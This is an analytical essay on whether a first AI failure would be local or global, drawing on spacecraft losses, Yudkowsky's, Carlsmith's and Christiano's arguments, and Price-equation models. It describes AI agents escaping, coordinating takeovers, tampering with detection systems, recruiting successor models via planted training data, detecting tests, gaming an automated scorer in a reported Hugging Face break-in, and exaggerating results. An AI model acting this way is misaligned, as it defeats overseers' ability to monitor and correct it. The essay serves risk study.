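# Local and global irreversibility of AI catastrophes, and what other developers can learn from them

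## What makes a failure local or global, and final or recoverable

Engineers in most fields improve their work by studying failures, their own and other people's. But researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) point out that an AI system might one day do irreversible damage, and that if the damage reached everyone, no one would be left to study it. Many lesser failures are just as permanent for those they harm, but outsiders can still learn from them.

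The loss of the Mars Observer space probe was final for the mission but not for humanity. NASA launched the probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. On 21 August 1993, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars, it began pressurising its fuel tanks, and controllers never heard from it again. Nobody could fly out to fix it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the case to argue that humanity will get only one real attempt at machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also notes that only the mission, not humanity, was limited to one attempt in 1993, which is why "you're still here to hear about it".

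### Who cannot recover, and who is left to learn

The word "irreversible" conflates whether a loss is final with how far final losses spread. A loss is recoverable if the party that suffered it can undo it or recover from it, and final otherwise. A failure is local if its final losses stop at one deployment (a single system at work in a single place), one firm or one country, so that outsiders can still act. The loss of the Mars Observer spacecraft, for example, was final and local. A failure is global if it leaves nobody able to correct course, because humans are extinct or have permanently lost control.

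Losses often become final because the damage reaches the means of repair. In November 1982 NASA radioed a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to help maintain an ageing battery. Yudkowsky recounts that the update overwrote the lander's antenna-pointing software, so it could receive no further updates. The Japanese probe Akatsuki could be recovered after its main engine failed in December 2010 and it flew past Venus, because its small steering thrusters still worked. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), in *Farewell, "Akatsuki"* (2026), describes how the team dumped the useless oxidiser to save weight, corrected the probe's course for five years as it circled the Sun, and put it into orbit around Venus in December 2015.

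An observer in 2013 might well have written Akatsuki off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failure to recover by some date does not make a loss permanent, and that anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed. It names three permanent outcomes for the whole world: extinction; a collapse that destroys the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, even if some people survive; and disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain meaningful influence over the future.

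Crossing the two questions gives eight cells.

| Who suffers the loss | Recoverable | Final |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | Akatsuki misses Venus in 2010 and reaches orbit in 2015 | Mars Observer falls silent in 1993 |
| One firm | Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, suspends operations after a ransomware attack in 2021, then restarts | A start-up runs out of money and closes |
| One country | A cyberattack cuts power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 | Germany defeats France in 1940 |
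| The world | COVID-19 | Human extinction, or permanent loss of human control |

The pipeline, the power cut and the pandemic come from *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on whether smaller AI disasters would push governments to act. The start-up and the fall of France are Yudkowsky's examples. France's defeat was final only for that war, since the French state came back afterwards, and most uses of "final" need a similar qualification. Whether a failure is final also depends on the level considered. In Yudkowsky's example, a shoe company gets many attempts at designing a good shoe but one attempt at staying in business. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people by the essay's figures. Every one of those deaths was final, but the pandemic was not a global failure, because societies kept the ability to change course.

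A warning shot is a harmful event, short of global failure, that shows a larger danger and could prompt others to act. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* uses the term more narrowly, for a public display of misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. A failure in any of the eight cells except the bottom right can be a warning shot. Everyone, including the victim, can learn from a recoverable loss, but only outsiders and successors can use the lesson of a final local one.

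The world could also reach the bottom-right cell without passing through any of the others. Sienicki and Sienicki set this out as a piece of accounting. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of escaping all three given that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The formula has no numbers filled in and predicts nothing by itself, but it is useful for keeping the terms separate. The product P(C) × Q, which does not appear in the sum, is the chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives and could learn from. The last term covers a world in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without any single noticeable event, so there might well be no warning shot.

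### What outsiders need in order to learn

Cross-developer learning occurs when one AI developer (an organisation that trains AI models) changes its practices because of another developer's failure. A local failure guarantees only that some developers survive. To learn from it, they must also find out that it happened, get a correct account of its cause, have the means and will to change, and have enough time to do so before the same thing happens again.

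Some failures go unnoticed, which is easy to forget because the ones that come to mind are those that made the news. A start-up that folds doesn't have to tell anyone why. The Ukrainian power cut did make the news but, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, left little lasting impression outside the security profession, whereas Colonial Pipeline, which involved no physical damage, led to queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House. The essay adds that a company whose AI model had helped someone build a pathogen might prefer to hide this.

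The loss of Mars Observer was obvious, but investigators could not prove its cause. The mission's flight rules had the probe switch off its transmitter while the tanks pressurised, to protect the transmitter's tubes from shock, so it sent nothing during the quarter of an hour or so in which it failed. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how the investigators worked without that data. They listed about 60 ways the probe could have failed, then ruled out faults that would not have silenced it at once, random faults that had no reason to occur in that window, faults that would have caused only a brief silence, and finally faults unconnected to the pressurisation. They concluded that the most probable cause was oxidiser that had seeped through valves during the eleven-month flight and met fuel in the titanium tubing. Laboratory tests left this account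 "supported (but not proven)", and the board could not exclude a short circuit, a failed pressure regulator, or a small explosive device that had shot out of its valve.

A second board, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, weighted the possibilities slightly differently. Its *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* also lists a failure of both computers and a failure of both transmitters. An engineer elsewhere could do little with such a list except guard against everything on it. Seventeen years later, according to JST, Akatsuki's engine failed because fuel and oxidiser vapours had reacted and clogged a valve. This fault is related to a burst pipe but not the same, and the similarity does not show that Japan's engineers had overlooked the American finding.

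People who agree on what happened in an AI failure can still disagree about what it was an example of. A comment on the essay *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who was discussing the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that a patch will fix. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* requires only that the public perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was. That perception may be enough to get a legislature to act, but a developer needs to know the actual cause to work out which part of its training or safeguards to change.

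Acting on a lesson costs money, even when the lesson is correct. The 1993 board that investigated the loss of Mars Observer could recommend, whatever the cause, that spacecraft send data home during critical events. But in 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander had no such data link during entry, descent and landing, because its managers had a very tight budget and would not pay for anything that did not directly help it land. The lander vanished on arrival, yet the decision had made sense for that mission, because telemetry cannot save a probe that is about to fail and nearly all of its value goes to the next one. An AI developer faces much the same incentive when it decides how much of its models' activity to record and how much to tell competitors.

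Developers may also want to act on a failure but choose the wrong remedy. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who tricks an AI model into helping with a bioweapon. AI companies could respond that the model was too stupid to see through the trick, and that the remedy is a smarter model. They could respond this way even if everyone knew what had happened and what part AI had played.

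The remaining factor is time. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks before its companion, Mars Polar Lander, was due to arrive. The lander was already most of the way to Mars, so engineers could change it only by radio command. JPL assigned more than 50 specialists to the problem. They listed the fault that probably destroyed the lander, a false touchdown signal that shut off the engines too early, but didn't pursue it because the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

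For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval at which important new capabilities reach users with the time it takes to assess and respond to them. If the interval is shorter, the next failure can arrive before the response to the last one. They caution that this doesn't always follow, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer can always delay a release. A disaster can also use up the extra time it was expected to provide. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* observes that a severe pandemic might absorb governments for years while AI development carried on at nearly its old speed.

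### Dispositions and their first expression

An AI failure can recur in a different model or at a different company if the systems share a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A system can have a disposition before those conditions ever occur, just as a wine glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The first expression of a harmful disposition is the first time it produces the harmful behaviour outside a test. Until then, there is no incident to report or for other developers to learn from.

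Ordinary testing and competition cannot weed out a disposition that has never been expressed. Suppose two models behave identically in every situation that either has encountered, and differ only in what they would do in one that neither has encountered. Both get the same test scores, training rewards and customer verdicts, so nothing in the process favours the safe one. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how a copy of a model stays or goes because of something it did: training carries forward copies whose actions earned rewards, customers give the next job to the copy that finished the last one, and platforms cut off a copy that breaks a rule. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) reaches a similar view from Aristotle's account of character as a stable organisation of dispositions, not a record of good conduct. The same output can come from different internal organisations,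 so approved outputs alone do not show which one a model has.

Some dispositions go unexpressed in testing only because they are rare. If a behaviour appears once in ten million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of catching it, but it will appear about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this problem. They estimate the probability that each test query draws out the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast behaviours at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. The method seems much less likely to help when the test queries don't include the triggering condition at all.

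Testers can try to stage the missing condition, and if the model reacts as it would to the real one, they can observe the disposition safely. Yudkowsky doubts that this will work when it matters most. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can tell the difference and know which sum is worth stealing. Selection may make the problem worse. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model populations of AI systems that compete to be copied while humans penalise those they judge to be self-serving. When the judging is imperfect and the penalties are very strong, the systems that spread are those that look compliant or evade control, even if none of them intends to deceive. This result is theoretical, but Lo and Zhao connect it to real conduct, including the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by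 agents that OpenAI was testing.

None of this establishes how probable a harmful disposition is. In the worst case, the disposition first affects behavior only once AI systems hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower all humans if they tried. People have long disputed whether humanity must face such a "first critical try". But a try can be critical without being likely to fail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of buying a bottle of water and taking a sip. This is a critical try because a drinker who wrongly assumes that the water contains no deadly poison can't learn from the mistake. People are still right to drink, because the assumption is almost certainly true.

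People can be so sure that a bottled drink isn't poisoned partly because many others have drunk from similar bottles, and because a single poisoning would be a local failure that the survivors would hear about. If an AI system's disposition first shows itself worldwide, there is no such record. Any confidence about that disposition has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what lower-stakes experiments reveal about the system's motives. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about how far those results carry over.

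## Arguments about when a first failure would be worldwide

The first time AI systems act on a harmful disposition, the failure can be global only if those systems are already strong enough to disempower everyone. Carlsmith uses this condition to define "first critical try", a phrase that writers on AI risk often use loosely, as the point when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage. Before then, no system could carry out a takeover, whatever its disposition. Afterwards, people are safe from a takeover only as long as no system with the advantage attempts one.

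People may not notice when AI systems gain the advantage. Any takeover attempt has some probability of success, and if that probability rises from one generation of models to the next, there may be no particular day on which the balance changes. There may also be several critical tries, because getting through one safely doesn't show how a stronger successor will behave.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

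Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AI agents must act and whether they must act together. He counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome. Copies in data centres on five continents can therefore be one agent, while similar models from two rival developers are two. He discusses the time available for correction mainly in the two correlation cases, and the other entries in the last column follow from his definitions.

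| Kind of advantage | What would make the first expression global | Would an earlier local failure leave time to correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Only if a weaker or less patient agent tried first and failed |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to take over, and act on it | Yes, if one of them exposes the plan early enough |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at nearly the same time, without any agreement | Hardly, because more failures arrive before people have dealt with the first |
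| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, and people fail to contain them | Yes, if people use the gaps between failures |

If an agent with a unilateral advantage behaved acceptably until it was strong enough to win, its first harmful act would be global. People would have an earlier, local failure to learn from only if some agent moved too soon, such as a weaker predecessor with the same disposition or an agent willing to gamble on poor odds. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single agent from reaching this position by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to it. This is harder if an agent can copy or improve itself quickly, or starts out far ahead.

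However, the rest of the world may come to rely on other AI agents to stop any one agent from taking over. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and people may need one AI agent to supervise another whose work they can't follow. The agents could then take over together, even though none could do so alone. Carlsmith thinks some group of agents will probably be in this position eventually if AI development continues unabated. People already live with something similar, since an army could often seize power in its own country if enough soldiers agreed to. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our comfort about such groups depends on their good intentions and how much on other obstacles, and whether those obstacles would also hold back AI systems.

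One obstacle to a worldwide failure is that plotting agents have to recruit others, and any agent they approach might refuse and warn people, which would keep the failure local. In a 2026 interview with Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of that year's break-in at Hugging Face, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that an independently built model would be more likely to expose a conspiracy than another copy of the same model. Cotra doubted that openly available models could keep the most advanced ones in check, because they would be so much less capable. Patel's suggestion also assumes that different developers' models have different dispositions. As a more direct precaution, Carlsmith would also deny agents any channel that people can't monitor, though he doubts that this would work against highly superintelligent ones.

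Cutting the channels does not prevent correlated failures. In Carlsmith's example, an agent escapes from a developer in one country and copies itself onto servers there. Later, a different agent does the same in another country, perhaps with no information about the first. The two might even be rivals. If this happens often enough and people can't contain the escaped agents, humans could lose control without any agent having planned this.

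How much people can do about a series of escapes depends on the time between them. If the escapes come a few days apart, the second arrives while everyone is still dealing with the first. If they come six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second. Cross-developer learning matters most in this slower case, because the second developer has six months to look for the same tendency in its own models. If it looks properly, there may be no second escape. A world that even a slow series of failures could destroy is worse off than one that only a sudden burst could overwhelm, because the failures could be much more loosely correlated and still destroy it. But people also have far more opportunities to avoid that position.

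### How one attempt could set off others

Agents that never communicate could still act at the same time if the same event gives all of them a reason to. Carlsmith mentions wars, natural disasters and breakdowns of social order. Any of these could make an attempt to gain power more likely to succeed, and so more attractive to many agents at once.

One agent's visible attempt could have the same effect. It might cause enough disruption to give other agents an opening. They might also expect people to tighten controls after catching the first agent, and act before they lose their chance. Or they might join in because they expect the attempt to succeed and want a share of the result. Even without prior agreement among the agents, a failure that would have stayed local among passive machines could trigger a global one.

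This makes warning shots less reassuring. News of an attempted takeover alerts other developers, but it may also reach other AI agents, and some of them might respond before the developers do. In that case, a developer that waits for a full account of the cause before restricting its own models could be too late, and a crude response within hours could be more useful than an accurate one months later. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the underlying problem.

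Carlsmith doesn't estimate how likely such a chain reaction is. It would require several agents that already want power and have held back only because their odds of success were poor. If there are no other such agents, a failed takeover by one agent is only a local failure, and developers can learn a lot from it.

### The argument that there is only one real try

Yudkowsky restated his case at length on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. It addresses people who see AI systems fail all the time without killing everyone and conclude that humanity will get many tries.

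Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition. A project can allow retries at many of its steps and still allow only one attempt overall. Engineers no doubt found and fixed some faults in Mars Observer before they lost it, but that did not give them a second try at the mission. Gradual events don't help much either. German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between crossings.

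Every experiment that humanity survives is an experiment on AI that could not or did not kill everyone. An AI system that reasons well will know whether it could win, just as a borrower can tell a ten-dollar loan from a billion-dollar one, so the safety of the experiment might itself affect the system's behaviour. In Yudkowsky's words, "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe." Statistical guarantees don't solve this, because they apply only when the new cases resemble the ones already tested. For example, the method that Jones, Tong and colleagues used to forecast rare behaviours extrapolates to many more queries of the same kind, not to a new kind of situation.

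NASA's engineers on Mars Observer knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but none of those tests reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that the step from today's AI systems to superintelligence is much larger than the step from a test chamber to space, and that AI developers understand how their models work internally far less well than NASA understood conditions on the way to Mars.

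Finally, a failure can also disable the means of correcting it, as happened with Viking 1. The lander's designers expected something to go wrong, so they built it to accept new software by radio. The faulty battery update, sent over that radio link, broke the link itself, so engineers could not send a correction. They tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact.

Yudkowsky argues that the Viking lander's radio link was a shallow answer to a deep problem, because nobody could go to the lander and repair it. Similarly, wings hold an aeroplane up but don't remove its weight, so it falls if they fail. He applies this to the proposal that several superintelligent systems could keep one another in order. He accepts for the sake of argument that this might work, but if it failed everyone would be dead, so the proposal doesn't give people more than one try. The same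 is true of a developer's power to retrain a model or shut it down. These powers are useful, but a failure that disabled them would leave the developer unable to repair the model, as with the lander.

### How much survivable failures can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, and thinks that an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup. But he rejects the idea that people can learn nothing about alignment before that try, because researchers can build and study small-scale examples of alignment failure, including ones in which a model deceives its developers.

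Christiano also expects fewer surprises. Developers train their systems continuously as capabilities grow, so he sees no reason for one drastic leap from weak AI to strong. Developers also train these systems to do impressive things, which weeds out any system that hides what it can do. So before an AI system could overpower humanity with some exotic technology, people should have seen systems that could do slightly less exotic things.

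Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated technology right on the first real attempt, as with the Moon landing, by practising under conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. He argues that whether AI permits such practice is a separate question from whether a failure would be final.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn something from weaker systems. He says that Mars Observer would have failed sooner if NASA had known less, but that NASA still hadn't learned enough. One commenter on *Irretrievability* observed that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from failures they survive will still hold for systems that could kill them. The commenter saw nothing in the essay that would settle this.

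Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, agreed in the same discussion. Marks thinks each new level of AI capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can lower that probability substantially. The size of the reduction depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones.

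Other comments show that small trials can teach a lot or very little about large ones. Given enough warning, people could learn much about deflecting a large asteroid by practising on small ones, because asteroids mostly just follow ballistic paths. But someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere would not be much reassured by a test of one a tenth as powerful. Small trials make a large one safer only if there is some reason why the danger would show up in the small ones.

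Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI is more like the bomb. He treats "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Putting the first rocket into orbit was very much a first try, but sending astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely is barely one. A new AI model may differ from its predecessors in design and training, and may also detect whether it is being tested. Kokotajlo compares this to spacecraft software with a variable that equals 1 during every test and 0 when astronauts are on board. The variable affects many other calculations, and no engineer can read the code. A model might also pass its tests without deception, but its views could change later, after long exchanges with other copies of itself.

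He expects several critical tries, because AI systems will help to build their successors and each generation could go wrong. If each of two independent tries has a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%.

The tries might well not be independent. A developer that gets one generation right may have found a method that works for the next, and a failure in one generation may spoil all the later ones. Kokotajlo puts the overall chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing as they now plan to, but this is a judgment, and he says he has no good way to calculate it. He says the odds would improve with realistic tests that a model can't recognise as tests, which make a later try less of a first, and with layers of monitoring and redundancy, which make it less critical.

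Yudkowsky has shown that surviving many small failures doesn't guarantee surviving a large one, and that neither gradual progress nor a plan for making corrections removes the danger, so it is a mistake to dismiss the problem on those grounds alone. His cases show that a project can fail because lessons from earlier work don't carry over, but they are little evidence of how often this happens. Some first attempts at hard things succeed. To conclude from "only one try" that we are "probably doomed", he needs further arguments about how AI systems work, most of which he makes elsewhere.

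His critics have shown that there is plenty to learn beforehand, but not that it will be enough. Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and the argument about hidden abilities covers only half of the problem. Training that rewards impressive results would expose a system that pretended to be weak, but not one that worked as hard as it could and would turn on people once it was able to win. Elsewhere in the same essay, Christiano accepts that at some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all behave well in training because doing so preserves their influence. So gradual progress gives people a fair view of what AI systems can do but a much poorer view of what they are disposed to do.

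Christiano also argues that developers may fail to learn even the lessons available to them, because companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. A rocket company whose rockets explode has to fix them before it can sell launches, but an AI company may face no similar pressure to solve alignment until it is too late.

People can draw the wrong lesson from failures they survive. One commenter on *Irretrievability* worried about a series of clumsy, failed AI takeover attempts. A company might cover up the earliest ones, then treat later ones as a cybersecurity problem, improve its defenses and declare the problem solved. People would come to think that AI takeovers don't work, while later models learned from the failed attempts what to do differently.

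### A local loss that grows unseen

A global failure could also begin when one company suffers an irreversible loss that nobody notices. Cotra described such a path in August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

The scenario starts when AI agents set up what Cotra calls a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that no employee launched, running on the company's own computers without working supervision. The agents then tamper with the systems that should detect them. The company sees nothing wrong, so it keeps buying computing power and training better models. The hidden agents get each new model to cooperate by sending it instructions once it is running or planting material in its training data. Meanwhile, the staff hand over more and more of their work to AI, until the hidden agents control the company's operations and the design of its future models. If governments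 and armed forces depend on those models by then, the agents could seize power by force.

The loss would become final for the company once the agents controlled every tool that its staff could use to find and remove them. Other developers and governments might still be able to act, but they would have no reason to, because the company would look healthy and would probably be releasing excellent products. Concealment and growth would then turn the local loss into a global one without a separate catastrophe.

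Cotra told Patel that the staff might not notice a thousand unauthorised AI agents, because they give work to agents all the time. They would also probably use AI to investigate. Cotra's own team relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records of the Hugging Face incident, and could not have ruled out that it was misleading them. Contradictions in an AI-written report might not raise much suspicion, since AI agents make odd mistakes anyway.

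This is why Cotra described the break-in as a major warning shot that might also be the last. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Later agents might hide better, and companies might fix the problem only superficially. Cotra judged that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covers the start of the path to a takeover and doesn't include a date for the takeover itself.

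The path is coherent, but a lot has to go right for the hidden agents. They must keep a common purpose through several generations of models, while the company trains each generation to have other aims. Any model they try to recruit might report them, and an alert employee might notice an unexplained bill for computing power. Cotra grants that slower AI progress would give people more chances to catch them, but she doesn't think a process that took twice as long would obviously be caught. She is most concerned with the leading companies because they have both the newest models and large amounts of computing power. By the time openly available models can do the same things, the leading ones will be capable of something worse.

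### Whether preventing small failures makes the first one worse

If the danger is that AI systems might hide a harmful disposition or wait to act on it, preventing small failures might be a mistake, because the systems would grow more powerful before anything went visibly wrong. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) defend a strong version of this claim in *AI Safety*. They present it as a philosophical puzzle whose conclusion most people will find hard to accept.

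They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so anyone who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a possible death. The argument about AI runs in the same way:

- A safety failure will occur. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
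- The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The premises do imply this, so the question is which of them to reject.

The most obvious candidate is that failure is certain. Suppose that a safety measure makes the first failure ten times as damaging. The measure still reduces the expected damage if it leaves less than a one in ten chance of that failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety can't stay ahead of growing power. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and that near-perfect safety needs precise control, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while causing damage doesn't. AI could help to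 improve the safeguards, but they say that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and the results would be worse the later this happened. These are reasonable worries about systems whose power grows without limit, but they don't establish that failure is certain.

Unlike a fall, which puts a climber back on the ground, an AI failure doesn't return AI to an earlier level of capability unless people decide to withdraw the systems involved, and even then other developers may carry on. Without that decision, leaving out the safety measure might just add a small failure now without preventing the large one later.

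Cappelen and colleagues consider an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but cuts total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that one should save the village, but reply that the AI case is less clear, because destroying the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

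That may be so, but the case for tolerating small failures then depends on other people learning from them. Elsewhere the same authors argue that fallible institutions would apply the lessons of an AI failure too slowly to keep up. These claims are hard to reconcile, because letting small disasters happen gains very little if people learn slowly from them, and if people learn quickly, the prospects for safety are better than the argument assumes.

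Another objection is that a larger failure might teach more, as a climber might change her habits after breaking an ankle but not after bruising a knee. The paper answers that if chalk makes one climb end worse, it makes every climb end worse. It concedes that it has no decisive answer to someone who thinks that a large first failure, but not a small one, would permanently end AI development. It also allows that measures that both prevent and soften falls, such as handles fixed to the rock, could be a great idea.

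A narrower warning still applies to measures that suppress the symptoms of a bad disposition without removing it. Jackson Wagner, commenting on *Irretrievability*, imagined a pessimist objecting to a patchwork of AI agents that check one another's work. In this objection, the patchwork would stop clumsy attempts at misbehavior and seem to work until a cleverer agent found a way to exploit it. Wagner called this a "checks and balances overhang". A developer runs the same risk if it trains away each bad act it observes without asking what else the model would do.

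Measures that uncover the disposition, by contrast, can reveal it without a failure. If a developer catches an agent trying to escape and nobody dies, the attempt doesn't count as a failure under the 10,000-death definition, but the developer can still learn from it and tell others.

### Conditions for a worldwide first expression

The arguments above, together with Sienicki and Sienicki's account of how local disruptions spread, suggest six conditions that would make a first failure worldwide. Not every route needs all six. For example, agents don't need to coordinate if one of them has a unilateral advantage or if they are correlated.

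- Reach: the harm extends to everything that people would need in order to recover. The number of copies of a model is a poor guide to this, since a small fault in a service that everyone depends on can do more damage than a large fault in an isolated one.
- Speed: the harm spreads faster than people can notice it, decide what to do and intervene. Automatic limits help here because they don't have to wait for a decision.
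- Coordination: enough agents are able to communicate and willing to act together, and none of them gives the plan away in time.
- Shared triggers: one event, such as a war or another agent's attempt at takeover, sets off the same disposition in many systems at once.
- Concealment: the disposition doesn't show itself in tests, or earlier local failures go unnoticed or get blamed on something else, so that no other developer knows to look for it.
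- Loss of the means of correction: the failure disables the monitoring, communications or authority that people would use to stop it, or they depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off. Backups protect against this only if they don't rely on the same network, suppliers or AI models as the systems they are supposed to replace.

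## Mathematical models of learning when some losses are final

A harmful disposition can disappear from a group of developers because those whose models have it go out of existence, or because they survive and change. The Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970, separates these two effects and applies to companies as well as to animals. Most of the other models below also come from biology or computer science. None of them uses measurements of AI developers, so they can be used to find mistakes in an argument but not to forecast what will happen.

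### Losing developers and changing them

Give each developer a number z, equal to 1 if its models carry the disposition and 0 if they don't. The average of z is then the share of developers that carry it. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change in this share between one date and a later one is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here w is a developer's fitness, which is its share of the later population divided by its share of the earlier one. A developer that disappears has a fitness of 0, and average fitness is always 1. The covariance Cov(w, z), which Gardner calls selection, is negative if carriers disappear or shrink more than other developers do, and positive if they do better.

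The other term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers changes inside the developers. Δz is −1 for a developer that drops the disposition, +1 for one that picks it up and 0 for one that doesn't change. E is the average over all developers. Multiplying by w excludes developers that no longer exist.

Suppose that five of ten equally large developers carry the disposition, and that it puts one of the five out of existence. Each of the nine survivors now makes up a ninth of the population instead of a tenth, so its fitness is 10/9. The selection term is

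Cov(w, z) = (4 × 10/9)/10 − 1/2 = 4/9 − 1/2, or about −5.6 percentage points.

The share of carriers falls only from 50% to 44%. Now suppose that two of the four surviving carriers see what happened and drop the disposition. The transmission term is

E(w × Δz) = −(2 × 10/9)/10 = −2/9, or about −22.2 percentage points,

which brings the share down to 22%. Copied lessons account for four fifths of the total fall. Without them, four of the five carriers would have to go under before the share fell that far. It wouldn't help much if customers punished the disposition too. Even if all of the lost developer's customers moved to developers without it, the carriers would keep 40% of the market.

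The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict how many developers will learn. Gardner recounts that critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, and replies that this is exactly what a child new to the game needs to know. The example assumes that half the survivors would change, and only studies of real firms can establish whether that is reasonable. But it does show that the loss of one developer in ten achieves very little unless others respond.

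The surviving developers' response could also make things worse. Harré (2025) points out in *From Firms to Computation* that organisations pass on knowledge to other organisations as well as to their own successors. If two of the developers without the disposition copied a surviving carrier's training methods, and nobody learned from the loss, six of the nine survivors (67%) would have it. The share of carriers would rise even though the only developer to disappear was a carrier.

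A developer usually has many models, which may differ, so one can treat the developer as a group and let z be the fraction of its models that carry the disposition. Harré gives a version of the equation for firms that contain both people and AI agents, with separate terms for selection between firms and selection within them. The two terms can have opposite signs. For example, an AI agent that exaggerates its results might get more work within a firm, and so spread there, while making the firm more likely to fail.

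An unexpressed disposition does not itself covary with survival, but it may still spread by association with other traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to language model training to track traits that training selects even though the reward doesn't target them. Something similar could happen between companies. If the training method that produces a harmful disposition also produces better products, carriers will gain customers. If the five carriers each grew by a fifth while the others stayed the same size, their combined market share would rise from 50% to about 55% before the disposition had any effect.

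The equation breaks down when every developer is lost. Fitness depends on shares of the later population, which must add up to 1, but there is no later population. The change in the disposition is therefore undefined, not zero. Averaging over possible futures, which biologists often do to remove the effects of chance, doesn't solve this, because a future without survivors has no fitness values to average. Leaving such futures out will give a picture of steady improvement, because the average then includes only futures in which some developer survived and could improve.

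### Populations that evolve towards extinction

Selection can also drive a population to extinction without any outside disaster. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. It happens because a trait that helps an individual compete with its neighbours may destroy the population once everyone has it.

Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020), in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, simulated soil microbes that release enzymes to break down dead matter. Making enzymes uses a cell's resources, but any nearby cell can eat the food they release, so a mutant that makes slightly less enzyme grows slightly faster. In a single well-mixed site, such mutants kept taking over until the cells made too little enzyme to survive. In simulations that started with about ten cells, most of the ten runs with mutation ended in extinction, while populations without mutation generally persisted.

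Enzyme production could survive on a grid of 100 separate sites. Small disturbances occasionally killed all the cells in one site, and cells from a neighbouring site moved in. Strains that fed themselves well grew faster and were more likely to colonise the empty sites. But the strains had to stay apart, because a mutant that got into a productive site would exploit it. The food also had to stay mostly where the cells made it. When it diffused quickly between sites, selection again favoured making less and less enzyme.

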